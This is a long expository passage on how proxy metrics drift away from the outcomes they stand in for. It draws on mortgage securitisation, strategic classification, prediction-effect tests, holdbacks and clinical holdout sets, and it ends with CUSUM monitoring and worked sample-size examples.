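People other than the users may respond to a system, especially if it determines what they earn. American mortgage lending before the financial crisis is a well-measured case. Lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors through securitisation, which turns loans into tradable securities. Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, but they couldn't verify what a loan officer might learn in an interview, such as that the borrower was likely to lose their job.

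A lender that sells a loan has much less reason to find out things about the borrower that investors can't observe than a lender that keeps it. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) argues that selling loans therefore changed the relation between what investors could observe and how often borrowers defaulted.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 applicants with a given credit score have a 5% risk of default, and the other 20 have a 40% risk. A lender that checks applicants carefully turns down the 20, so a model fitted to its loans predicts a default rate of 5%. If the lender stops checking and accepts everyone, the actual rate rises to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%, even though the applicants and their credit scores haven't changed.

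In the working-paper version under the same title, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied securitised subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued between 1997 and 2006. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006, which suggests that lenders had stopped using most other information.

They then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was less common, and applied it to later loans. It predicted too few defaults from 2001 onwards, and the error grew as securitisation increased. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, the borrowers a lender would have learned the most about from an interview. The errors were smaller for borrowers who had fully documented their income and assets.

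Falling house prices don't fully explain the model's errors. The model already predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, while prices were rising. When Rajan and colleagues re-estimated it over a moving window and included house prices for the two years after each loan, about half of the error remained. They also fitted a model to early low-documentation loans and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000. Its average error was close to zero, so the method doesn't produce the errors by itself.

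The evidence that lenders changed their behaviour is strong but observational, and the default model didn't cause securitisation. The case matters for proxies because lenders' income came to depend on a few reported characteristics. Lenders then had little reason to consider the unreported ones, and the old relation between the reported characteristics and default no longer held. Economists use the term "Lucas critique" for the general point that a statistical relation estimated under one set of incentives may not hold when those incentives change.

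Loan applicants can also respond to the model that scores them. Some lenders in developing countries calculate credit scores from how people use their phones, because past patterns of use predict repayment. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built a smartphone app in Kenya that recorded phone use. According to *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), participants earned a reward if the app classified them as having a high income. Those who could see how much weight the app gave each behaviour tended to change their behaviour in the direction that helped them, though by very different amounts. Those who couldn't see the weights often changed it in the wrong direction.

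Secrecy therefore made manipulation less effective in this experiment, but people still changed their behaviour. Even misguided attempts to influence an algorithm's output add noise to the data. The results are also evidence against models of strategic behaviour that assume everyone responds perfectly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* argues that the existence of stable solutions in the standard model depends on that assumption.

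Björkegren and colleagues also tested rules that account for how hard each behaviour is to fake. Suppose the number of texts someone sends and the number of years they have kept the same phone number predict income equally well. A robust rule gives more weight to the years, because people can't increase those as quickly as they can send more texts. In the experiment, rules of this kind classified people more accurately than standard machine learning did.

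Creators on video or music platforms could respond in a similar way. If a service ranks videos by the share of viewers who finish them, creators have a reason to make shorter videos. An ordinary A/B test would be poorly suited to detecting this. While the new ranking covers 1% of viewers, creators have little reason to change anything. After launch they may make shorter videos, which any users kept on the old ranking would also see. Comparing the two groups would miss the part of the effect that they share.

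### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

A team may not know whether its predictions affect outcomes. Comparing people who received different predictions doesn't answer the question, because those people already differed in ways that led the model to its predictions. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test called OPAB, which assigns each person a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss and later compares the two groups' outcomes with a standard statistical test. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the predictions had an effect.

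If the outcome occurs with probability α₀ after a prediction of 0 and α₁ after a prediction of 1, they estimate that each group needs

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

people at the usual 5% significance level. For the patient whose risk is either 50% or 10%, this gives about 10 people per group. For retention of 42% against 40%, it gives about 4,650. Both figures are too low for planning an experiment, because at this size the test misses a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the effect takes roughly twice as many people.

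Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "region of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with a given number of people. With 1,000 people per group and an outcome rate near 40%, this region includes any difference below about 4 percentage points. Many product changes affect retention by less than that, so a negative result would not show that a proxy is safe from this problem.

They tested OPAB mainly on simulations and on six public datasets to which they added artificial effects of prediction. Their one real case came from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not detectably in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was so small that even tests on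 samples of 100,000 detected it only 52% of the time.

An item's position is not really a prediction about a shopper, so this case tests the statistics more than the idea. OPAB can also miss effects that differ between people, because the averages will match if a prediction helps half the population and harms the other half equally. Gower-Winter and Krempl did not study outcomes that arrive late, which are the reason for using a proxy. Nor could a hospital ethically tell doctors at random that seriously ill patients are at low risk. The assistant's team could more easily offer personal help to randomly chosen users, whatever their scores, and measure how many stay.

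### Whether a better-looking version stays better

When a team replaces one version of a system with another, it needs to know how each performs in the world that it creates. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call this improvement fidelity in *When Better Gets Worse*, a paper about AI agents that repeatedly propose changes to themselves. A cheap test, the verifier, estimates the improvement from the old policy π to the new policy π′ as

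Δ_V = J_V(π′) − J_V(π)

where J_V is the verifier's score. The actual improvement is

Δ* = J(π′; M[π′]) − J(π; M[π])

where M[π] is the world as it becomes once policy π is in use. Fidelity is high if the two quantities have the same sign and rank the proposed updates in the same order. In the documentary example, cutting promotion from 2 to 1.5 looks like a gain of 0.13 while viewers' interest stays at its old level. Once interest has adjusted, the change is a loss of 0.44.

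A verifier can be accurate overall and still be wrong about the updates an agent proposes. Wang and colleagues prove this with a verifier that ranks a long list of policies correctly, except that it swaps the scores of two neighbours. With 100 policies, its rank correlation with the truth is 0.99999. But if the agent always proposes moving from the better of those two policies to the worse, the verifier is wrong every time. Each mistake does very little harm, since the two policies are almost equally good. Still, the example shows that a proxy's average accuracy across past experiments is weak evidence of its accuracy on the changes an optimiser will propose next.

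In simulated games of Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, Wang and colleagues measured how often an update that looked better turned out to be worse. This happened to 2.5% of such updates when opponents had one step to adapt and 51.7% when they had eight. In 51 of 90 decisions across two poker games and Melting Pot, a multi-agent simulation, the verifier's top choice was not among the truly best options.

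Testing every candidate in deployment would be too expensive, so Wang and colleagues developed a rule, PIVOT-KG, for choosing which ones to test:

1. Score every candidate with the cheap verifier.
2. Use earlier pairs of cheap and realistic tests to estimate how far each score is likely to be off.
3. For each candidate, calculate how much a realistic test would be expected to reduce the loss from choosing the wrong one, divided by the cost of the test.
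4. Test the candidate with the highest value, update the estimates for all of them, and repeat until the budget runs out.
5. Choose the candidate with the best estimate, or keep the current version if none seems better.

Suppose candidate A has an estimated gain of 3 with almost no uncertainty, B has an estimated gain of 2.5 that could easily be off by 2, and C has an estimated loss of 5 that could be off by 1. The rule tests B, because only B's result is likely to change the decision.

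Wang and colleagues compared PIVOT-KG with spreading the same number of tests evenly over the candidates. Regret is the gap between the best available option and the chosen one, so lower is better.

| Simulation | Regret, even spread | Regret, PIVOT-KG | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 0.046 | 0.009 | 0.036 (0.014 to 0.064) |
| Kuhn poker | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.002 (0.000 to 0.006) |
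| Melting Pot | 1.742 | 0.836 | 0.906 (−0.784 to 3.401) |
| Driving, eight candidates | 0.0435 | 0.0055 | 0.0380 (0.0300 to 0.0474) |

The rule clearly helped in Leduc poker and in the driving simulation, made almost no difference in Kuhn poker, and had an uncertain effect in Melting Pot. The driving result comes from a redesigned experiment, after two earlier versions were inconclusive at their main budgets. In the first version, PIVOT-KG did worse than the even spread when each decision had a single test. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rule is useful only when the verifier's errors are large enough to change the decision and the realistic tests are precise enough to correct them.

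All of this evidence comes from simulations, in which a realistic test takes moments and researchers can replay the same starting conditions for both versions. A company would have to run a long experiment for each test. If that experiment covers only a small share of users, it measures the new version largely under conditions created by the old one, before creators, lenders or other third parties have responded to the change. PIVOT-KG also corrects the verifier using earlier pairs of quick and realistic test results, and the relation between the two can drift just as the relation between a proxy and its outcome can.

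## Continuous holdbacks

A team can keep measuring a change after launch by leaving some randomly chosen users on the old version. This group is called a holdback, or a holdout at many companies. If the team keeps the holdback until the true outcome is known, it can measure the change's effects on both S and Y under current conditions. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement among practitioners that a company can learn a great deal from even a few such long-run comparisons.

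### What each design estimates

The simplest design holds users back from a single change. According to Schultzberg, Spotify often follows an A/B test with a rollout that stops at 90% of users, while the other 10% keep the old version for several weeks. The company can then check whether a change that raised the proxy also raised retention at, for example, six weeks. He reports no results from these rollouts.

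A cumulative holdback keeps the same users off every change launched in a period. Comparing them with other users measures the combined effect of those changes, including interactions between features that separate tests can miss. According to *Don’t be a Holdout holdout*, a post by Statsig, which sells testing software, most product teams on Facebook's core app hold back 1–5% of users for six months, measure the combined effect, and then start again with a new group. Etsy keeps 8% of its traffic out of all experiments for a quarter.

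The result also depends on the comparison group. GrowthBook, another testing platform, compares the holdback with everyone else, including users who took part in failed experiments. *Two ways to measure the cumulative impact of experiments*, by Goetz-Weiss and Cai, describes a design with an extra group of 1–5% of users who skip all experiments but receive every winning change. Suppose the winning changes raise retention by 0.76 percentage points, but at any time a fifth of the other users are in a failing test that lowers it by 0.5 points. Comparing the holdback with everyone else then shows a gain of 0.66 points, which is what happened during the quarter. Comparing it with the extra group shows the full 0.76 points that future users will get.

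Spotify's *Lesson 4*, part of a course on experimentation, instead ends a cumulative holdback by giving half of the held-back users all the changes at once after the quarter and keeping the other half on the old version. Both halves have the same history, and the team can measure first-week S and later Y from a single starting date. In Spotify's example, the quarter ends on day 91 and the evaluation on day 121, but an outcome measured after 60 days would require the evaluation to run until at least day 151. Releasing three months of changes in one day may also cause a larger novelty effect than gradual launches would.

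A team can give a slice of its users a randomly chosen option from all those available, instead of keeping one old version. With five answer styles, a single experiment yields five pairs of average S and average Y, which provide some evidence about the slope. If the outcome is 60-day retention, each user has to keep the same style throughout, because choosing a new style at random for every answer would show how each style affects reactions but not retention.

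The last design keeps the model from influencing some decisions, as in the holdout sets that Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose. Analysts fit the next risk score only to patients whose doctors did not see the current one, which avoids the bias from naive updating. The AI assistant's team could similarly exclude some users from the programme that offers personal help to people with low reaction scores. The team could then use the excluded users' records to measure how retention depends on the score when nobody gets help.

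### From a holdback to the proxy relation

Suppose a change raises the assistant's reaction score by 2 points in the first week and 60-day retention by 0.76 percentage points, both relative to the holdback. The ratio of the retention effect to the score effect is 0.76 / 2 = 0.38, the same as at validation. If retention rises by only 0.16 percentage points, the ratio is 0.08.

A single holdback gives the team only one point for drawing the line, which is not enough to determine the effect slope. This ratio equals the slope only if the line passes through the origin, meaning that a change with no effect on S also has no effect on Y.

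The change that also slows the assistant's answers breaks this condition. It adds 2 points to the score, but the delay lowers retention by 0.3 points, so retention rises by a net 0.46 points and the ratio is 0.23. The team might conclude that the slope has fallen from 0.38, although nothing has drifted. Another change with the same delay and a 4-point gain in the score would raise retention by 1.22 points. The line through the two results has a slope of (1.22 − 0.46) / (4 − 2) = 0.38.

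A cumulative holdback hides differences between the changes it combines. Suppose better answers add 3 points to the score and 1.5 points to retention, while a larger thumbs-up button and flattery together add another 3 points to the score but lower retention by 0.3 points. The overall ratio of retention gain to score gain is 1.2 / 6 = 0.2. The team would get the same result if every change had a ratio of 0.2, so it can't tell that half of the score gain came from changes that lowered retention.

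Quarterly holdbacks give four data points a year, but a trend line through them reflects both differences between the changes tested and drift from quarter to quarter. The problem grows with the number of proxies. Sigerson and colleagues point out that estimating a surrogate index from experiments alone requires at least as many long-run experiments as the index has components.

The team also has to measure the effects on S and Y in the same groups, rather than take the effect on Y from the holdback and add up the effects on S from the tests that led to each launch. Goetz-Weiss and Cai explain why such sums are too high. If a change has a true effect of 5% but must show at least 6% to be statistically significant, it launches only when chance has inflated the estimate. Suppose the launch tests add up to a gain of 4 points in the score when the real gain is 2. Dividing the measured 0.76 by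 4 gives 0.19, and the team would wrongly conclude that the relation had halved.

A holdback checks the proxy only if someone also measures the true outcome, Y. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) lists impressions, daily active users and content quality as typical team goals that platforms measure against a holdback over 6 to 12 months. A team that compares only impressions learns how much it has changed its proxy, but not how Y has changed.

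### How many users to hold back

When the treated group is much larger than the holdback, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the holdback. The number of people it needs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the retention rate and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 is for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 60% retention and a difference of 0.76 percentage points, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.24 / 0.0076², or about 33,000 people.

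That is enough to show that the change has an effect, but only just enough to learn anything about the proxy. The margin of error on the retention effect would be about 0.53 points. If the effect on the score is known precisely, a measured retention gain of 0.76 points would give a ratio of 0.38, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.65.

The team needs about 52,000 people to detect the 0.60-point difference between a gain of 0.76 points and one of 0.16. This treats the forecast of 0.76 as exact. If uncertainty in the old slope gives the forecast a standard error of 0.1 points, the number rises to about 67,000. Beyond a standard error of about 0.21 points, no holdback is large enough, because the forecast itself is too uncertain for the team to detect a 0.60-point difference reliably.

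Showing that a drifted proxy still has some value is even harder. Distinguishing a gain of 0.16 points from zero takes about 736,000 people.

A small holdback also requires a large user base. The figures below are for detecting 0.76 points and account for uncertainty in the treated group.

| Share held back | People held back | Total users needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33,000 | 3.3 million |
| 5% | 34,000 | 690,000 |
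| 10% | 36,000 | 360,000 |
| 50% | 65,000 | 130,000 |

Spotify's end-of-quarter test splits the holdback in half, so it would need 130,000 held-back users to reach the same precision. A design that compares the holdback with a winners-only group of equal size needs 65,000 users in each group. If each group is 5% of users, the company needs 1.3 million users in total.

The business loses less than these numbers may suggest. If the change works as forecast, holding back 33,000 people means about 250 fewer retained users. Detecting a smaller effect means losing more users in total, even though the expected loss per person held back is smaller. For an effect of 0.16 points, holding back 736,000 people means nearly 1,200 fewer retained users.

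### The optimal size of a holdout set

A hospital that uses its holdout set to train the next risk score has a different problem. More held-out patients make the next score more accurate, but each of them goes without the current one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

cost(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

N is the total number of patients and n is the number held out. k₁ is the average cost per patient treated without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost per patient whose doctor uses a score trained on n people. "Cost" can mean the number of people who fall ill.

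They prove that one best size exists under four conditions:

- the cost per held-out patient doesn't depend on how many there are
- more training data always makes the score more useful
- a score trained on enough data does better than no score, and one trained on too little does worse
- each additional patient improves the score by less than the one before

At the best size, the harm from holding out one more patient equals the benefit to everyone who will use the improved score. If the score's excess cost falls in proportion to 1/n, so that k₂(n) = c + a/n, the answer is

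n = √(aN / (k₁ − c))

Suppose there are 400,000 patients, going without a score causes 2 more cases per thousand patients than a perfect score would, and a is 0.5. The best holdout size is then 10,000. Holding those patients out causes 20 extra cases, and the score's remaining errors cause about 20 more among everyone else. A holdout set that is 5,000 too small adds 10 cases to the total, while one that is 5,000 too large adds about 3, so it is safer to err on the large side, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also advise. The best size grows with the square root of the number of patients, so the best share to hold out shrinks as the population grows.

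They applied the method to the pre-eclampsia score in a population of 5 million with about 80,000 pregnancies a year. If the hospital system refits the score every five years, N is 400,000. In their model, doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest estimated risk.

| Method | Best holdout size | Share of pregnancies | Expected cases over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula for k₂(n) | 10,271 (90% interval 8,103 to 12,438) | 2.6% | 8,172 |
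| Flexible curve for k₂(n) | 13,313 | 3.3% | 8,164 |

The two sizes differ by 3,000 women, but the expected totals differ by only eight cases, so the exact choice hardly matters in this range. The numbers are illustrative, however, because Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues had no access to the original patient records and estimated the learning curve from synthetic data. They also state that aspirin reduces the risk to 63% of its untreated level, but their formula uses 37%. The case counts are therefore less reliable than the general finding that a few per cent of patients would be enough.

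They also prove that if N patients arrive each year, the total cost of the best holdout strategy grows in proportion to N^(2/3), so a population 1,000 times as large has about 100 times the cost. Never updating the score, or refitting it to patients whose doctors used it, makes the cost grow at least in proportion to N.

The exponent comes from balancing three costs. Ignoring constants, the hospital holds out N^(1/3) patients for each update and makes N^(1/3) updates a year:

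- The number of people held out each year is N^(1/3) × N^(1/3) = N^(2/3).
- Each score has an error proportional to 1 / N^(1/3), which costs N^(2/3) across N patients.
- The drift between updates is proportional to the time between them, 1 / N^(1/3) of a year, which again costs N^(2/3).

The proof assumes that risk drifts gradually, that the score's squared error falls as 1/n, that harm is proportional to this squared error, and that patients arrive independently at a steady rate. It also requires more frequent updates as the population grows. With a million patients a year, the formula implies an update every few days, which is impossible if the outcome takes months to observe. If the interval between updates is fixed, the total harm under the holdout strategy also grows in proportion to N, so the N^(2/3) rate no longer holds. The argument for a holdout set still holds, because the total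 harm comes close to that of a hypothetical hospital that could observe untreated risk without holding anyone out.

### What long holdbacks have found

Facebook kept a randomly chosen group of users, which it called the minimal-integrity holdout, on a version of its feed whose ranking formula had fewer terms for post quality. According to Cunningham and colleagues, removing the terms against clickbait and "adsfarm" content had the largest effect. After one month, the holdout users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active overall.

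A team judging the quality terms on the first month alone would have removed them to raise activity. But the case doesn't show drift, because early activity may always have been a misleading guide to the long-run effect of clickbait. The evidence is also incomplete. The one-month figure comes from an internal Facebook document, the two-year result comes from a book by Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues don't say how large the later decline was.

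YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the holdback. This account, quoted in a 2017 book by Doerr, again gives no figure for the eventual gain.

Other long holdbacks have supported the proxy. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years. These users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to stay than users whose feed ranked posts by predicted engagement. Users in Twitter's holdback, which began in 2016, saw about 38% fewer posts a day. But the ranked feeds also used quality terms and many other signals, so the results don't isolate the effect of optimising for engagement.

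Randomised traffic at Thumbtack, an online marketplace, showed that a proxy reward tended to favour the wrong messages. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chose between about five push notifications for each user. It learned from a same-day signal that stood in for conversion within 30 days, the outcome the company cared about. Users with a stronger same-day signal were more likely to convert. But in traffic that received messages at random, the messages with the best same-day results tended to have the worst 30-day conversion. The rank correlation was about −0.8, and measuring the signal over a longer window made the correlation positive.

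This is weak evidence because it covers only five messages. Five options in random order would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 13% of the time, and Lee and colleagues call the case an anecdote. They also don't report having validated the reward against randomised experiments earlier, so it may have been wrong from the start. Their simulations show more clearly how the mistake arises. In one, the proxy had a correlation of +0.77 with the outcome across individuals but −1.0 across options, and choosing the option with the best proxy led to an outcome 50% below that of choosing at random.

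Thumbtack then deployed a different reward and chose messages at random for 10% of traffic. In the new data, the same-day signal would again have favoured messages that ranked from the middle to the bottom on a 25-day measure. The new system had no detectable effect on the overall business result. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the messages performing almost equally in the segment that produced most conversions. That near-equality also makes the 25-day ranking uncertain. They did not randomly assign users to the old and new rewards, so they did not test whether the new one was better.

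### The cost to the people held back

In medicine, a holdout set seems to conflict with a doctor's duty to use the best information available. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) reply in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that a hospital without a holdout set may end up with an inaccurate score for everybody. Held-out patients go without the score, but they can still receive every treatment, and their doctors still use their own judgement.

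This reply is stronger for the population than for the individual. In the model of Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, the people held out in one period bear the burden, and patients in the next period benefit. A woman held out during her pregnancy may never use the improved score. Chislett and colleagues accept that withholding scores may require informed consent, even though British doctors don't need consent to use a score.

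Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, and a score trained on them would be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Random selection avoids this bias but takes the choice away. Holding out whole hospitals or regions gives every patient in one place the same care, but creates what Chislett and colleagues call "postcode lotteries". None of the three methods satisfies every ethical principle, and the possible harm to patients matters more than the method. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider a holdout set easier to justify for tooth decay than for a life-threatening condition, and acknowledge that in some settings no patient should go without a score.

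Online companies limit the harm with time limits and exceptions. Meta's *Integrity holdouts* describes a holdout made up of posts instead of users. Meta leaves a small sample of rule-breaking posts online to measure the effect of removing them. It delays removal by at most seven days, and never for severe violations such as child exploitation. The harm still falls on the people who see those posts, though nobody selected them for the holdout.

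Short limits also reduce what a company can learn. A seven-day delay could not have revealed the decline that Facebook saw after two years, and a group released after six months probably would not have either. One compromise is to keep a very small group for years and a larger one for a quarter at a time. The small group can reveal only large effects. With 5,000 people and 60% retention, a difference would have to be nearly 2 percentage points to be detectable.

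Holdbacks also take up engineers' time, because someone has to keep the old versions working. According to Goetz-Weiss and Cai, the switches for completed experiments have to stay in the code until the holdback ends, and the users in it are unavailable for other tests. They work for Datadog, which sells a statistical alternative to holdbacks, but Sigerson and colleagues list similar drawbacks, as does Statsig. The alternative adds up the results of past tests after correcting them for chance inflation. It avoids these drawbacks but assumes that the distribution of effects stays stable, so it can't serve as an independent check for drift.

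### Leakage between the groups

A holdback should show what would happen if everyone used the old version. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) uses the term "global treatment effect" for the difference between giving everyone the new algorithm and giving everyone the old one. An ordinary comparison doesn't measure this effect if both algorithms learn from the same data. Suppose the new version tries out recently published videos and learns from clicks which ones people like. The old version also learns from those clicks, so it performs better than it would have on its own.

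*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls this symbiosis bias and looks for it in a large recommendation system. An experiment there had randomly assigned whole countries to an algorithm that promoted recent content. Among countries that kept the old algorithm, people engaged more with the promoted content where past viewing had been similar to that in the treated countries. Leakage would produce this pattern, but the similarity was not randomly assigned, so countries with similar viewing may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

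One remedy is to train each algorithm only on its own users' data, but groups of unequal size would bias the comparison. With a 5% holdback, the old version would learn from 5% of the data and the new one from 95%, so the old version would look worse partly because it had less data. Brennan and colleagues describe splitting users into three parts: a holdback, a treated group of equal size, and everyone else. The old version is trained only on the holdback's data and the new version only on the treated group's, so neither has more data to learn from. Both still perform worse than they would with data from all users, and one may be affected more than the other.

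*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping all the data and weighting it. A separate model estimates the probability that each record came from the treated or the control group, and each algorithm gives more weight to records that its own group was likely to produce. Brennan and colleagues caution that these probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

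Leakage matters less for checking a proxy if it shrinks both effects by the same proportion. If it reduces the gain in the reaction score from 2 points to 1.2 and the gain in retention from 0.76 to 0.456, the ratio of the retention gain to the score gain is still 0.38. However, the team would need 2.8 times as many people to detect the smaller effect on retention, and the two effects may not shrink by the same proportion.

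People can also carry effects from one group to the other, as creators do when they adapt to a new ranking. Cunningham and colleagues note that the chronological holdbacks measured effects only on viewers, not on creators or other users. In a hospital, doctors may learn what the score tends to flag and use that knowledge when treating patients who have no score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues regard lasting changes in doctors' habits as another kind of drift, which the holdout set will capture. A hospital system could keep the groups separate by assigning some doctors only to held-out patients.

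Randomising whole hospitals, regions or groups of friends reduces both kinds of leakage, but the sample is less informative because people in the same cluster resemble each other. With clusters of 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.01 between members' outcomes, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 999 × 0.01 ≈ 11 times as large. A holdback of 33,000 would then have to grow to about 360,000 for the same precision.

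### People who leave and products that change

Some people stop using the product before a holdback ends. If the true outcome is retention, the team can still count everyone it originally assigned, since leaving is part of the outcome. The proxy score is harder to compare because only people who still use the product can be scored. Suppose 600 of 1,000 held-back users stay, with an average score of 60. In an equal-sized treated group, 608 stay, and the 8 additional people are unhappy users with scores of 20. The treated group's average is 59.5, so the change appears to have lowered the score although nobody's score fell. Measuring the score in the first week, before many people have left, largely avoids this problem.

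People in a fixed holdback also gain experience, so a group drawn only from users at launch contains only experienced users a year later. In the earlier example, each point of the score lowers retention by 0.1 among experienced users, while the slope for the whole population is 0.08. The holdback would therefore show a negative relation even though the overall relation is still positive. The team can avoid this by randomly assigning new users to the holdback as they join.

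While a holdback runs, the product it is compared with keeps changing. Twitter's holdback compared a chronological feed with the current version of the company's ranking algorithm. Sigerson and colleagues point out that such an experiment measures the effect of a sequence of treatments, and that an algorithm trained on new data changes even if no engineer edits it. They list as an open problem how to separate the effects of the individual refinements, or to predict the effect of the final version.

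A sequence of versions also makes it unclear which S to pair with which Y. At Cursor's pace of a new coding model about every five hours, a user could encounter up to 288 versions in 60 days. First-week reactions would cover only the earliest versions, while retention at day 60 would reflect all of them. A company could freeze one version for a small treated group and compare that group with the holdback, but the result would apply to a version that everyone else had stopped using two months earlier.

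Spotify's quarterly procedure makes the comparison clearer without stopping development. The company releases all the changes to half of the holdback at once, and the next holdback starts from the version in place when the previous one ended, so each comparison measures only that quarter's progress. Spotify warns against leaving out changes whose effects seem small, and recommends recording any that the company couldn't withhold, such as some infrastructure changes. It also lets teams automatically exclude held-back users from experiments, because a single experiment that includes them by mistake contaminates the group.

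## Monitoring for divergence between proxy and outcome

A holdback lets a team compare a change's predicted and actual effects. One comparison is rarely enough to tell whether the relation between S and Y has drifted, so the team has to track the results over time and decide in advance what should trigger an alarm. It also has to choose the statistic carefully, because some common ones look normal even when the effect slope has fallen close to zero.

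### Five statistics and what they miss

| Statistic | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall | predicted effect on Y minus measured effect | errors in opposite directions, which cancel out |
| Calibration by group | whether predicted and actual retention match among, say, new users | groups that the team doesn't record, and changes in the causal effect of S |
| Effect slope | rise in the effect on Y per unit of effect on S | recent drift, because the estimate needs many finished experiments |
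| Sign agreement | share of experiments in which S and Y moved the same way | a slope that has fallen but is still positive |
| Rolling correlation | how closely recent values of S and Y move together | a change in the size of the slope |

The shortfall is the simplest to compute. If the AI assistant's team predicts a retention gain of 0.76 percentage points and measures 0.16, the shortfall is 0.60 points. But a side effect such as slower answers also produces a shortfall, so the team still has to find the cause.

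Checking calibration by group reveals errors that cancel in the average, such as predicting retention 3 points too low for new users and 3 points too high for an equal number of experienced ones. It also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent groups, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

A rolling estimate of the effect slope measures the right quantity but reacts slowly. Suppose the team finishes two long experiments a month and fits the slope to the latest 12. Three months after the true slope suddenly falls from 0.38 to 0.08, half of those experiments still predate the fall, so the estimate is about 0.23.

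Sign agreement is least useful for detecting drift when measurements are precise. With a holdback of 33,000 people, a true gain of 0.76 points almost always measures as positive, while a gain of 0.16 does so about 72% of the time. The lower agreement gives some warning of drift, but only because the measurements are noisy. With ten times as many people, a gain of 0.16 measures as positive 97% of the time, so sign agreement gives almost no warning.

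Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so when there is little noise, it barely changes if every effect on Y shrinks by the same proportion. It also varies a lot in short windows. With 20 experiments, chance alone can produce a correlation anywhere between about −0.44 and +0.44 even if S and Y are unrelated.

The chart of the correlation across users is probably the most misleading, and it is also the easiest to make. In the earlier free-time example, the slope across users was 1.18, of which 0.38 came from the score itself and 0.8 from free time. If the score's own contribution falls to 0.08, the slope is still 0.88. A team that sorts users into ten score bands and plots each band's average retention against its score will still find a correlation close to 1.

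The chart may not change. If free time also becomes more important to retention, and its contribution grows from 0.8 to 1.1, the slope across users is 0.08 + 1.1 = 1.18, the same as before.

### The CUSUM chart

A team that tests each new result separately can overlook a small shortfall that persists for weeks. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence across results.

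Suppose the team keeps one change under test and adds about 6,700 new users to its holdback each week. The standard error of each week's retention effect is then about 0.6 percentage points, if the treated group is much larger. The chart takes four steps:

1. Divide the week's shortfall by its standard error to get x(t). If the team predicted 0.76 points and measured 0.10, x is 0.66 / 0.6 = 1.1.
2. Subtract an allowance, k, so that small random shortfalls don't add up.
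3. Add the result to last week's total, and set the total to zero if it is negative.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a limit, h.

As a formula, this is

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + x(t) − k)

With k = 0.5 and h = 4, eight weeks of data might look like this:

| Week | x(t) | x(t) − k | C(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
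| 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.6 (alarm) |

No single week reaches 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, but the total passes 4 in week 8. The total was last at zero in week 2, which suggests that the drift began in week 3.

The team gets the week 8 alarm on day 116, because the last of that week's users join on day 56 and their retention takes 60 days to measure. If the drift began on day 15, the alarm comes 101 days later, and the outcome delay accounts for 60 of those days. A team that makes launch decisions weekly will have made about 14 of them using the old slope. It could cut the delay by 46 days by charting 14-day retention instead, but 14-day retention is itself a proxy for 60-day retention.

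Choosing h means trading false alarms against speed. If weekly results are independent and normally distributed, with an average shortfall of μ standard errors, the average number of weeks of data before an alarm is approximately

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

where Δ = μ − k and b = h + 1.17. If Δ is zero, the answer is b². A fall in the gain from 0.76 to 0.16 points gives μ = 0.60 / 0.6 = 1.

| Limit h | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect μ = 1 | Weeks to detect μ = 0.5 |
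|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 6 | 17 |
| 4 | 338 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 938 | 10 | 38 |

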